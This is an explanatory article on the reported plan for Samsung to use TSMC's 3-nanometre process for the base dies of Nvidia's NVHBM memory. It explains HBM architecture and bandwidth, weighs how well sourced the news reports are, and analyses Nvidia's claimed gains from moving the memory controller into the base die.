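# Samsung's reported use of TSMC's 3-nanometre process for Nvidia's NVHBM base dies

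## High-bandwidth memory and the chip at the bottom of the stack

On 18 October 2026 the Seoul Economic Daily reported that Samsung Electronics will use the 3-nanometre process of its Taiwanese rival TSMC for the bottom chip of NVHBM, a custom memory that the American chip designer Nvidia announced in August. Nvidia has asked all three large makers of such memory (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) to use that process, according to Reuters' *Samsung to use TSMC technology for Nvidia’s next-generation memory chips* (2026), which relays the newspaper's account.

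High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory chips that sits beside a processor and exchanges data with it over a very wide and fast connection. The chips are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the kind of working memory found in nearly every computer and phone. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares a module of ordinary server memory with a stack of HBM4, the current generation, when both run at 6.4 gigabits per second on each wire. The module delivers 51 gigabytes per second. The stack delivers 1,638, or 32 times as much, because it has 2,048 data wires to the module's 64.

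HBM's wide interface adds to its cost. According to Ma and Patterson's figures, the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DRAM got cheaper. Buyers pay the higher price because AI processors have few good alternatives to HBM.

### Why AI accelerators wait on memory

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks; Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known examples. A large language model running on one produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, from memory, though some models use only part of their weights for each token and need only that part read. It also reads the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the conversation so far. As *TileLens* (2026), a paper on memory layout,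 points out, each weight is used only once per token, so the rate at which data arrives limits how fast the model can produce tokens.

The usual estimate of the time per token is (W + K) / B, where W is the size of the weights, K the size of the KV cache and B the peak bandwidth of the memory. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 GPU can read at most 3,350 gigabytes per second, so one pass over the weights takes about 4.8 milliseconds, and a single user cannot get more than about 209 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic units are.

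Real hardware can fall well short of that ceiling. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measures models with 7 to 8 billion weights that serve one user at a time. Nvidia's L4, a modest GPU with less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth, reached roughly 81% of its peak, while the H100 reached only 27%. For small models and single users, faster memory therefore increases speed much less than the formula predicts.

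Data centres mostly run larger models for many users at once, and they benefit more from extra memory bandwidth, though the benefit varies. Operators can process several users' requests together, so that the accelerator reads the weights once for all of them. This reduces memory traffic for the weights but not for the KV cache, because each user has a separate one. At the start of an answer, the accelerator processes the whole prompt in parallel, and its speed is often limited by its arithmetic units rather than by memory bandwidth.

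Over the long run, arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that memory now limits the speed of language models more than arithmetic does. It adds that reasoning models worsen the problem because they generate long stretches of intermediate text before they answer.

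### From the top of the stack to the processor

The core dies at the top of the stack are the DRAM chips that store the data. (A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer.) The HBM4 standard from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 core dies, each holding 24 or 32 gigabits. The largest stack, with sixteen 32-gigabit dies, holds 64 gigabytes.

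HBM4 divides the memory into 32 independent channels. Each has 64 data wires, split into two pseudo-channels of 32. Each core die serves only some of the channels, and the stack reaches its full speed when all the channels are busy at once. *RoMe* (2025), a paper that proposes a different organisation for HBM, traces the path of data out of a core die. A bank, which is a block of memory cells, fetches 256 bits and sends them to a buffer. The bits then cross the die's internal wiring and go down to the chip at the bottom of the stack. Sending 256 bits over the 32 wires of a pseudo-channel takes eight transfers, or one nanosecond at the standard's rate of 8 gigabits per second per wire.

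A through-silicon via (TSV) is an electrode that passes vertically through a chip and connects it to the chips above and below. SK Hynix said in a 2024 press release, carried by EDACafe as *SK hynix Partners with TSMC to Strengthen HBM Technological Leadership*, that a design can have thousands of TSVs. According to *DL-PIM* (2025), a paper on computing inside memory, each channel has its own TSVs for addresses and data, while all channels share the power supply.

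The TSVs end in the base die, the bottom chip of the stack, which passes data between the core dies and the processor. Engineers also call it the logic die. The TSVs occupy its centre, and other areas hold test circuits and the PHY, the physical interface circuit that sends and receives electrical signals between chips.

The base die sits on the interposer, a layer of silicon that also carries the processor and contains the wires between the processor and the stack. Yogananda and Li (2026) assume in *Beyond Host-Side Control* that an HBM4 interface is 8 millimetres wide along the processor's edge. Its 2,048 data wires are therefore packed 256 to the millimetre, counting all wiring layers together. Silicon can carry wires that fine, unlike an ordinary circuit board. TSMC calls its version of this assembly technique CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), which Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC signs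 MoU with SK Hynix for HMB4 production* (2024) describes as a proprietary way of connecting GPU and HBM. According to the review of AI hardware cited above, shortages of interposer and stacking capacity have repeatedly held back accelerator production.

The processor, at the other end of those wires, has a second PHY for every stack. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has eight stacks. Yogananda and Li estimate that the processor's side of each interface measures 8 by 2.5 millimetres, so eight stacks would occupy 160 square millimetres of silicon and 64 millimetres of edge. This is a rough calculation from a generic estimate, not a measurement of Rubin, and they also cite a smaller interface of 15 square millimetres. Either size takes up a good deal of space that could otherwise hold arithmetic units.

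### What the base die does, and where the control sits

In standard HBM, the memory controller, the circuit that schedules reads, writes and refreshes, sits on the processor next to the PHY. The base die relays the controller's commands to the core dies and data in both directions.

Suppose the processor needs 32 bytes from an address. The controller first translates the address into a channel, a pseudo-channel, a bank, a row and a column. The request then waits in a queue until its bank is free. A DRAM bank can have only one row of cells open at a time, so if the wrong row is open, the controller sends one command to close it and another to open the right row before it sends the read command. Each command must wait a minimum time after the ones before it. A good controller reorders the queued requests so that the data wires are seldom idle.

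The controller also maintains the memory. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor, and the charge leaks, so the controller must issue refresh commands at regular intervals (3.9 microseconds in Yogananda and Li's model of HBM4). It also counts how often the processor opens the rows of each bank, because opening one row many times can corrupt its neighbours, a fault called RowHammer. Taller stacks have more banks, so they need more of this work. All these commands cross the interposer along with the data.

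News coverage can be unclear about this division of labour. Edaily (2026), a South Korean business daily, calls the base die the GPU's "brain". The 2024 SK Hynix release is more accurate for standard HBM, since it describes the GPU as controlling the memory.

A JEDEC standard defines the interface between the memory controller and the HBM stack, so a processor designer can build one controller and buy stacks from several makers, even if their base dies differ internally. In custom HBM, the maker designs the base die for one customer, so stacks from different makers are not automatically interchangeable. NVHBM is custom HBM, and Nvidia puts its own memory controller inside the base die.

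### Working out the bandwidth

The peak bandwidth of a stack is the number of data connections times the speed of each one. Engineers give the speed in gigabits per second and the result in gigabytes, and a byte has eight bits, so a division by 8 follows:

bandwidth = connections × gigabits per second per connection ÷ 8

Samsung began mass production of HBM4 in February (Samsung, 2026). The memory has 2,048 data connections, each running at 11.7 gigabits per second. At 8 bits per byte, that works out to a total of about 3.0 terabytes per second.

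Samsung's own announcement gives a higher figure, a maximum of 3.3 terabytes per second. That is what 2,048 connections deliver at 13 gigabits per second, which Samsung gives as the product's top speed; it calls 11.7 the consistent speed. Samsung's statement that bandwidth per stack has risen 2.7 times over HBM3E, the previous generation, also matches the top speed. An HBM3E stack with 1,024 connections at 9.6 gigabits per second delivers about 1.23 terabytes per second, so the gain is 2.7 times at 13 gigabits and 2.4 times at 11.7. The JEDEC standard specifies 8 gigabits per second, or 2.0 terabytes per second per stack.

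These are all maximum figures. A program gets somewhat less because a channel may carry no data while the memory refreshes or changes rows.

### Foundries, process nodes and the move to logic

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC makes chips only for other companies, and sells none of its own. Alongside its memory division, Samsung has a foundry division that competes with TSMC, which is why a Samsung order to TSMC is news.

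Foundries sell their work by process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as "3-nanometre". A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Decades ago the number roughly matched a dimension of the transistor, but today it is only a name. Within one foundry, a smaller number means a later process, with smaller transistors that generally need less energy to switch. The numbers are not comparable between companies, so the labels alone don't show how far Samsung's 4-nanometre process is behind TSMC's 3-nanometre one. TSMC uses names such as N12, N5 and N3 for its nodes, and N3P is an improved version of N3.

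The difference between DRAM and logic processes matters more for the base die. DRAM makers tune their processes for dense capacitors and for transistors that leak very little charge, and they use few layers of wiring to save money. A logic process, the kind used to make processors, is designed for fast transistors and has many layers of wiring. Logic circuits can be built in a DRAM process, but Ma and Patterson note that they are slower and use more power.

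SK Hynix used its own technology for base dies up to HBM3E, which was adequate while the base die did little more than relay signals. HBM4 then doubled the data connections from 1,024 to 2,048, and makers wanted the base die to do more. When SK Hynix signed up with TSMC in 2024, it said a logic process would let it pack additional functions into the limited space. Kwon (2026), in *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계*, an article for the South Korean outlet iNews24, likewise attributes the change to the base die's growing list of functions and the need for speed and power efficiency. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) also credits the logic process with making the 2,048 connections possible.

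At a presentation in Amsterdam in November 2025, TSMC said that a base die on its N12 node would run at 0.8 volts, compared with 1.1 volts for the DRAM process used in HBM3E, according to a second-hand report by TrendForce (2025). Because a transistor's switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, this change alone cuts that energy by nearly half. TSMC expected the base die as a whole to be about 1.5 times as efficient. These are projections from the company selling the process, but there is no doubt that efficiency would improve.

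Memory makers could meet the HBM4 standard without going to a foundry, as Micron did by building its own base die. In its *MU Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Micron described an "internally developed and manufactured advanced CMOS logic base die" (CMOS is the standard type of circuit in modern chips) and gave its HBM4 a bandwidth above 2 terabytes per second. AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes* (2024) had said that memory makers' factories lacked the equipment to make logic dies economically, if they could make them at all, which is fair for the most advanced nodes but too strong as a general statement.

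The three makers have ended up with three different arrangements for HBM4:

| Maker | Base-die process for HBM4 | Who manufactures the base die | DRAM process of the core dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 4-nanometre | Samsung's foundry division | 1c |
| SK Hynix | 12-nanometre, by press reports | TSMC | 1b |
| Micron | In-house logic process, node not named | Micron | 1-beta |

Samsung has stated its entries publicly. SK Hynix confirms that it adopted TSMC's logic processes with HBM4, but the 12-nanometre figure comes from the Korean press, including Edaily and the Chosun Daily, and TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026) repeats their account. Three nanometres would be a new base-die node for all of them.

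### Two numberings that reports mix up

The last column of the table has its own system of generations, and it is easy to confuse with the generations of HBM.

Each version of HBM counts as a separate generation, including those with an E suffix. The order is HBM, HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E. HBM4 is therefore the sixth generation, and HBM4E, on which NVHBM reportedly builds, is the seventh.

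Each DRAM generation is a manufacturing process for the core dies. When DRAM features shrank below 20 nanometres, the makers stopped publishing exact sizes and began calling their processes "10-nanometre class", labelling successive versions 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. Micron uses Greek letters for the later ones, so its 1-beta belongs to the same generation as the others' 1b. 1b is the fifth generation and 1c the sixth. SK Hynix (2025) dates its development of 1c to August 2024. The class name does not correspond to foundry nodes either, so a "10-nanometre-class" core die is not one step ahead of a 12-nanometre base die.

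HBM generations and DRAM generations do not advance together. SK Hynix's HBM4 is sixth-generation HBM with fifth-generation DRAM, while Samsung's HBM4 uses sixth-generation DRAM. Samsung's HBM4E, which it first sent to customers as samples in May 2026, is seventh-generation HBM but still uses sixth-generation DRAM, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Ships World’s First HBM4E 12-Layer Sample, Solidifies Memory Technology Leadership*. Samsung intends to move to the next DRAM process, 1d, only with HBM5E, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Eyes 2nm Base Die for HBM5, 1d DRAM HBM5E* (2026).

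Reuters reported in October that Nvidia wants "sixth-generation DRAM technology" for the core dies of NVHBM. The phrase refers to the 1c DRAM process, though readers could confuse it with HBM4, the sixth generation of high-bandwidth memory. Samsung already uses 1c for its HBM4 core dies, but SK Hynix and Micron would have to use a later DRAM process than they use for HBM4.

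## What the Seoul Economic Daily reported and how firm it is

The newspaper published its report on a Sunday, and Reuters relayed it in a short item the same day. Business Standard's *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026) is the same item under a new headline. On Monday morning the Taiwanese news site Newtalk ran two articles with details Reuters had left out. In *破天荒！韓媒：三星應輝達要求 下一代HBM基礎晶粒採用台積電3奈米製程*, 張 (2026) gave Nvidia's reported reasons for the request. In *輝達一聲令下！三星破天荒首度當台積電客戶 3奈米製程成關鍵*, 黃 (2026) named the process Samsung might use if TSMC ran short of capacity.

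Newtalk labels both articles as compiled reports, meaning the writers worked from other media. All of this coverage therefore goes back to one newspaper article, so the number of headlines is no reason to trust it more.

### Who stands behind each claim

The backing differs from claim to claim. The table follows the attributions that Reuters gives.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Nvidia asked Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to use TSMC's process for NVHBM base dies | Unnamed "industry sources" |
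| Nvidia asked the same three for 1c DRAM in the core dies | The same industry sources |
| Samsung will use TSMC's 3-nanometre process | The newspaper, no source given |
| Samsung accepted Nvidia's requirements after an internal review | The newspaper, no source given |
| Samsung will keep in-house production for standard HBM and for other customers' custom HBM | The newspaper, no source given |
| Samsung is assessing its own foundry as a fallback | One unnamed source |
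| NVHBM has Nvidia's memory controller in the base die and is meant to standardise implementation across suppliers | Nvidia |

Only the last row is attributed to a named company, and it concerns the product's design, not the factory that makes the base die.

"Industry sources" could mean employees of Samsung, Nvidia, a rival or an equipment supplier. Someone inside Samsung could know first-hand what Nvidia asked of Samsung and how Samsung answered, but would probably have heard about the requests to SK Hynix and Micron from somebody else. Nvidia knows what it asked of all three, and TSMC may know too. Unless the newspaper had a source at Nvidia or TSMC, its account of Samsung's decision is probably better informed than its account of what Nvidia told SK Hynix and Micron.

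The 3-nanometre figure has a similar weakness. Reuters gives it for Samsung's plan, but says only that the request to the three suppliers was for TSMC's process. 黃 says the request itself specified 3 nanometres. The newspaper probably meant the same process throughout, since the reported purpose of the request is for all suppliers to build the base die the same way. Still, the figure is better supported for Samsung than for the other two suppliers.

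Such a request would fit Nvidia's past conduct. Before HBM4 went into volume production, TrendForce reported that Nvidia was pressing its suppliers for 10 gigabits per second per connection, well above the JEDEC standard of 8. Choosing the factory for part of a supplier's product goes much further than asking for more speed, but Nvidia has the same leverage in both cases.

Samsung's acceptance is central to the story, but it means less than some headlines imply. A supplier can accept a customer's requirements long before anyone signs an order. None of the three accounts mentions a contract, a finished design or a sample.

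The newspaper also described the arrangement as the first time Samsung has worked with TSMC "at the HBM manufacturing stage". TSMC already handles finished HBM stacks when it assembles accelerators, but a TSMC-made chip inside a Samsung stack would be new.

The accounts differ most on Samsung's fallback. According to Reuters, Samsung is assessing whether its own foundry could make NVHBM base dies if demand exceeds what TSMC can supply. 張 reports this too, but also writes more broadly that Samsung has not ruled out using its own factories to develop and produce NVHBM. Only 黃 specifies Samsung's 2-nanometre process. Each writer may have chosen different details from the original article, but the 2-nanometre figure has the least support of any detail in the coverage.

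### From the August announcement to November

Nvidia announced NVHBM on 26 August 2026. According to Kwon, Nvidia planned to design and validate it with the main memory makers, so talks about how to build the base die would have been a normal part of the work from then on.

On 16 September, in one of the first reports that autumn to link Samsung's custom HBM to TSMC, Kwon wrote, citing the industry, that Samsung was keeping both its own foundry and TSMC as options for the base dies. Samsung would combine a TSMC-made base die with its own DRAM if a customer's design called for it. Kwon added that Samsung had not finalised a contract with any customer to use TSMC's process. The article discussed NVHBM as an example of where custom memory was heading, but did not name Nvidia as the customer behind Samsung's interest in TSMC.

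*Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026), published the same day in the Taiwanese trade daily DIGITIMES, described a wider scramble among memory makers for foundries. Within a few weeks, there had been reports that Samsung was pairing its own foundry with TSMC and that SK Hynix was considering Intel alongside TSMC. Micron had confirmed that TSMC would make its next-generation base die.

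Micron, one of the three suppliers, has confirmed that it is moving its base die to TSMC, which supports part of the October story. SK Hynix had worked with TSMC since HBM4. Only Samsung had not declared a role for TSMC in its stacks, which is why the story centred on Samsung even though the report covered all three companies.

The report about Intel fits less well. If Nvidia wants every NVHBM base die from TSMC, SK Hynix would have little reason to use Intel for that product. SK Hynix could still want Intel for other customers' memory, or it could have been considering Intel before Nvidia made its request. Hsiao's summary does not specify the product.

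Between September and October, reporting on Samsung added a named customer, a process and a decision. An internal review during those weeks would explain the change. The two reports are consistent, but this is weaker support than it seems, because journalists covering the same companies in the same city may well have talked to the same people.

Samsung's quarterly earnings call on 29 October and TSMC's statement in early November about a different rumour both followed the October report, but neither settled whether the report was accurate.

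### How companies and markets responded

Reuters, 張 and 黃 carry no statement on the report from Samsung, TSMC or Nvidia, and no refusal to comment either.

Samsung could have addressed the subject eleven days later, when its executives spoke to investors. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, summarised the call for iNews24 without mentioning NVHBM or TSMC. The summary may have left out a passing mention, but it suggests that Samsung made no announcement, since a South Korean technology reporter would very likely have reported Samsung confirming an order with its main foundry rival.

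The executives did discuss related products. They said Samsung had sold its entire HBM supply for 2027 at its target prices and customers were still asking for more. They also said it planned to begin mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and raise output in the second half. 东方财富网's *三星电子财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the opening remarks, attributes the same timetable to Jaejune Kim, who leads memory sales.

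Samsung also said that the 4-nanometre base die under its HBM4 had reached a yield (the share of chips that work) among the best in its foundry's history, although mass production had only recently begun. This is consistent with the newspaper's account, in which Samsung uses TSMC for one customer that insists on it and its own process for everyone else. It is equally consistent with Samsung having made no decision about TSMC, so it does little to confirm or refute the report.

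Foreign media had reported that TSMC was considering making 3D DRAM, a proposed kind of memory with its cells stacked in layers, at Nvidia's request. In November, a TSMC spokesperson replied that the company was concentrating, as always, on its core foundry business and would remain a supplier to the logic industry, according to 이 (2026) in *TSMC '메모리 반도체 사업 진출설' 공식 부인…“기존 파운드리 집중*. The Korean headline presents this as a denial that TSMC will enter the memory business. The statement has no bearing on NVHBM base dies, because they are logic chips that TSMC would make to another company's order, which is foundry work even though the finished product is closely tied to memory.

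Share prices are a poor guide to how investors judged the report. The first trading day after it was Monday 19 October, and chip shares had just fallen sharply. According to a headline linked from 張's article, the main American index of semiconductor shares fell 3.83% on its latest trading day, its eighth daily loss in a row, and 11% over the week. TSMC's American shares fell 2.28% that day. Any move in Samsung or TSMC shares on the Monday would have reflected both the news about base dies and whether the wider fall was ending or continuing. None of the three accounts of the newspaper's story gives a share-price reaction.

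The sums at stake would also be hard to see in Samsung's valuation. Its chip division had third-quarter sales of 147.1 trillion won, including 140.7 trillion from memory. The foundry work Samsung would hand to TSMC is small by comparison. Access to Nvidia's memory orders is more significant, but investors already knew that Samsung sells memory to Nvidia.

The same accounts quote no analysts, but two trade journalists give their own assessments. 黃 takes the news to mean that TSMC's role in high-end memory would grow and that large AI customers now have more influence over how their suppliers make things. Hsiao, writing a month earlier, before the report appeared, saw foundries competing for the base die and warned against assuming that a second source must be cheaper.

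### An earlier 3-nanometre report

In December 2024 another Seoul newspaper, the Korea Economic Daily, published a very similar story about SK Hynix. According to TechNode, which relayed it, SK Hynix would use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for the base die of HBM4 for its key customers. Unnamed sources expected a prototype as early as March 2025 and deliveries in the second half of that year, with Nvidia as the main buyer. The newspaper said the new base die would perform 20 to 30% better than a 5-nanometre one.

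According to TrendForce's account of the same report, SK Hynix had moved up to 3 nanometres because major customers had demanded more advanced memory. General-purpose HBM4 and HBM4E would have a 12-nanometre base die from TSMC. The newspaper expected the change to widen SK Hynix's lead over Samsung, which was planning a 4-nanometre base die.

The story correctly named TSMC as the foundry, but this was already known because SK Hynix had announced the partnership months earlier. The 3-nanometre base die does not seem to have appeared. According to press reports, the base die in SK Hynix's HBM4 uses a 12-nanometre process, and the company's reported interest in 3 nanometres for HBM4E would hardly have been news in 2026 if the HBM4 it was selling to Nvidia already used that process. A separate 3-nanometre version for one customer is conceivable, but the later reports do not describe one.

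The expected lead over Samsung in base dies did not appear either. Samsung carried out its 4-nanometre plan, and its base die almost certainly uses the more advanced of the two processes.

There was already reason to doubt the story when it appeared. A month earlier, in November 2024, Asia Business Daily's *TSMC "Direct Production of HBM4 Base Die"* reported that TSMC was preparing 12-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes for HBM4 base dies. A 3-nanometre version would have been a late change to a product that customers expected within a year. SK Hynix may have considered the change and then dropped it, in which case the story's sources may have accurately described a real plan. Reports on chips in development are often wrong because companies change their plans after sources describe them.

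A second, looser precedent involves Samsung itself. The same Asia Business Daily article, *Collaboration with Competitor TSMC*, reported that Samsung had followed SK Hynix in hinting at cooperation with TSMC. It raised the question of whether this willingness to work with a rival had improved Samsung's chances of supplying Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just spoken of speeding up approval of Samsung's memory. When Samsung's HBM4 reached mass production in 2026, its base die came from Samsung's own foundry. Earlier talk of Samsung and TSMC sharing an HBM product therefore did not lead to a shared base die. Because Samsung had only hinted at cooperation, this precedent tests the Seoul Economic Daily's 2026 story less directly than a reported decision would.

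Two cases are too few to give an error rate, but they are a reason to treat the 3-nanometre figure and Samsung's use of TSMC as plans that could still change. The 2026 report has better support than the SK Hynix story had. Nvidia has publicly announced the product and said it is meant to make suppliers' versions alike, and Micron has confirmed that it is moving to TSMC. Nvidia's controller also has to work inside the base die, and chip designers have to redo much of a circuit's physical layout when they move it to another foundry's process. Samsung would therefore need Nvidia's involvement to switch to its own foundry, which it might not need for a base die of its own design.

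However, the newspaper also reported that Samsung is already studying whether its own foundry could make some of these chips, which suggests that even the newspaper's source does not regard TSMC as the only possible manufacturer.

### Undisclosed terms

The accounts of the October report don't give the size of the order in wafers, base dies or finished stacks. 黃 cautions that the size of the orders and the timing of mass production still need confirmation. Samsung's statement that its 2027 HBM is sold out doesn't establish the order's size, because 권 gives no breakdown of that supply by product, and it may or may not include NVHBM.

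No price has emerged for the base die or the complete memory either, so outsiders cannot work out how Samsung and TSMC would split what Nvidia pays for a stack.

The closest public guide to timing is Samsung's plan to begin mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027. NVHBM reportedly builds on HBM4E, so Samsung is unlikely to deliver it in volume before then. This is an inference from a different product's schedule, and a custom version with a new base die could come considerably later. Nvidia's target date for finishing qualification (its testing of a supplier's part before volume use) is also unknown.

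It is also unclear who would contract with TSMC for the base dies. The headline of 黃's article describes Samsung as becoming a TSMC customer for the first time, which implies that Samsung would order and pay for them. The text establishes only that Samsung decided to use TSMC's process. Nvidia already buys its processors from TSMC and could in principle order the base dies too and have them delivered to Samsung for stacking.

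## How NVHBM moves the memory controller into the base die

Unlike the base die in standard HBM, the one TSMC would reportedly make for Samsung's stacks also contains Nvidia's memory controller. NVHBM is for XPUs, Nvidia's word for AI accelerators that other companies design. Nvidia offers it through NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets those companies' chips connect to Nvidia's rack-scale systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* stresses that NVHBM does not replace commodity HBM. Nvidia says its future GPUs will use the same technology.

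Nvidia has described NVHBM only in outline, but researchers have published fuller designs that work in much the same way. *StreamDQ* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by SK Hynix employees, and *TokenStack* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) both describe such designs. Yogananda and Li tested the idea most directly, by simulating an HBM4 stack with the controller on the processor and then with some or all of it in the base die. The details of NVHBM's route below, such as the use of packets, are based on these designs and are likely but not confirmed.

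### One read request by both routes

When an XPU in a standard HBM4E system needs 32 bytes of a model's weights that aren't in its caches, the request goes to the controller at the XPU's edge. The controller sends commands across the interposer from one PHY to the other, then up the TSVs to the core die. The data come back by the same route, and the controller checks them for errors before passing them to the circuit that needs them.

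With NVHBM, the request goes to a much smaller circuit at the XPU's edge, which wraps the address in a packet. A custom PHY sends the packet over a narrow, fast link to a matching PHY on the base die, which also holds the controller. The controller does the same work as before, but sends its commands straight up the TSVs. The core die's part does not change. The data come down to the controller, which checks them and returns them to the XPU in a reply packet.

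DRAM commands therefore no longer cross the interposer, which now carries only requests, data and write confirmations. The base die also refreshes the memory without commands from the XPU. This frees a little room on the command wires. In Yogananda and Li's simulation, refresh and RowHammer protection took up 0.4% of the command slots in a stack of four core dies and 1.63% in a stack of sixteen.

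The extra link makes each read slower. If a signal takes 10 nanoseconds to cross it, an isolated read takes 20 to 23 nanoseconds longer, because both the request and the reply must cross it. An accelerator reading weights can hide most of this delay by keeping many requests in flight at once, and total bandwidth in the simulation stayed within about 1% of the standard arrangement. When the simulated crossing took 40 nanoseconds, streaming bandwidth fell to between 84% and 93% of the standard figure, because the limit of 128 outstanding requests per channel was too low to cover the longer delay.

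Nvidia has not said whether every part of the controller moves. Address translation and error checking could stay on the XPU while the rest goes into the stack. Yogananda and Li tried this split too, and it saved 15.6 square millimetres of processor area per stack, compared with 16.9 for moving everything.

### Why the connection can be narrower

According to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), the drawback of JEDEC's common standard is that its interface needs a very large number of fairly slow wires. In NVHBM, Nvidia designs the circuits at both ends of the link, so the link can use its own protocol with fewer, much faster wires.

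In Yogananda and Li's model, the link uses fewer but faster data wires than standard HBM4. HBM4 has 2,048 data wires, each running at 8 gigabits per second, for a total of 16,384 gigabits per second. Their link runs each wire at 32 gigabits per second, so it needs only 512 to carry the same amount. It has separate wires for each direction, which brings the total to 1,024, half as many as HBM4.

A faster link also needs less of the processor's edge, a scarce resource because every memory stack and every other fast connection competes for it. The saving is

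share of edge saved = 1 − k × (density of the wide interface ÷ density of the link)

Density here means bandwidth per millimetre of edge, and k is the link's total capacity in both directions divided by the stack's peak bandwidth. The wide interface carries 2.05 terabits per second per millimetre, and the link carries 10.5. If the link can carry the stack's peak bandwidth in each direction, k is 2 and the interface takes up 61% less edge, so an 8-millimetre interface shrinks to about 3.1 millimetres.

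The interposer then has half as many data wires to route. The explainer *How do you get more data to the processor faster?*, from the American custom-chip designer Marvell, describes the standard interface as so large that it already makes some aspects of packaging extremely complex. However, the remaining wires are no easier to place at the processor's edge. If 1,024 of them leave along 3.1 millimetres of it, there are about 330 per millimetre, compared with 256 for the standard interface, and each runs four times faster.

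Moving the controller and narrowing the link are separate changes, although Nvidia presents them together. Yogananda and Li also simulated a processor that kept its controller and sent ordinary DRAM commands over the narrow link, and bandwidth again stayed within 0.3% of the standard design. Most of the area saving also comes from the link. Replacing the PHY frees 15.1 of the 16.9 square millimetres saved on the processor, and removing controller circuits frees the other 1.8. In its developer post on NVHBM, Nvidia also attributes the area savings mainly to a redesigned PHY.

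Putting the controller in the base die reduced link traffic by 26% for scattered reads and writes, because the processor no longer had to send separate commands to open and close rows. It increased traffic by 12.5% for long sequential reads, because the packets describing the requests took more bits than the few commands they replaced. Reading a model's weights is closer to the sequential case, so an AI accelerator may see little reduction in link traffic.

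### Nvidia's figures

Nvidia compares NVHBM with standard HBM4E in both its announcement and the developer post:

| Quantity | Announcement | Developer post |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per stack | Up to 30% more | Up to 30% more |
| HBM power | 15% less | 15% less, or "up to" 15% |
| PHY and support area | No figure | Up to 67% less |
| XPU area for compute | Up to 25% more | Up to 25% more in one place, up to 30% in another |
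| XPUs in a 1-gigawatt data centre | No figure | Up to 15,000 more |
| End-to-end performance per XPU | No figure | 30% more |

Counterpoint Research says only the 67% figure can be checked, because it follows from the number of pins. Nvidia has not disclosed which HBM4E it used as the baseline for the other figures.

The bandwidth claim depends heavily on the baseline. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* lists standard HBM4E at 12 gigabits per second per connection, or about 3 terabytes per second per stack. Adding 30% gives about 4 terabytes per second. SK Hynix has already previewed an HBM4E stack that reaches up to 4 terabytes per second, at 16 gigabits per second per connection, according to Wccftech's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*. NVHBM would therefore only match that product unless Nvidia used a fast version of HBM4E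 as its baseline.

Moving the controller left bandwidth almost unchanged in Yogananda and Li's simulation, so the move alone would not produce the extra bandwidth. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported that Samsung, at the Hot Chips conference in August, listed the number and spacing of TSVs and the number and speed of the PHY's connections among the limits on HBM bandwidth. A new link can remove the limit at the PHY, but a 30% gain also needs core dies and TSVs that can supply data fast enough.

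The PHY claim fits the simulation well at HBM4 speeds. Yogananda and Li's link takes up 4.9 square millimetres on the processor, while the PHY of a standard interface takes up 15, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Taiwanese design company GUC. Replacing one with the other saves 67%, the same as Nvidia's figure, though this may be a coincidence. HBM4E moves 50% more data than HBM4, but its PHY is the same size in GUC's figures. If the link had to grow in proportion to the data, the saving would drop to about 51%.

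Nvidia could avoid that with a denser link. According to Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions*, Marvell has announced one that carries 20 terabits per second per millimetre, almost twice the density in the simulation. Nvidia could also provide less capacity for writes than for reads, since running a language model involves far more reading than writing. So 67% is achievable with published technology, but it requires a better link than the one Yogananda and Li modelled.

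Nvidia's developer post gives the gain in compute area as 25% in a table of benefits and again near the end, but as 30% with a drawing of the chip. Nvidia does not explain the difference. The percentages may be measured against different areas, because the table refers to "compute die area" and the drawing to silicon "for compute or other features". Nvidia also claims "up to 80% more usable silicon across the entire layout" from simpler interposer routing, without defining the layout or what makes silicon usable.

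By a rough calculation, Yogananda and Li's complete move frees about 12 to 17 square millimetres per stack, depending on the size of the original PHY, or 95 to 135 for an XPU with eight stacks. That is a 25% gain if the XPU previously had 380 to 540 square millimetres for compute, as one large die surrounded by eight stacks could. An XPU with two large dies sharing the same eight stacks would gain a much smaller percentage.

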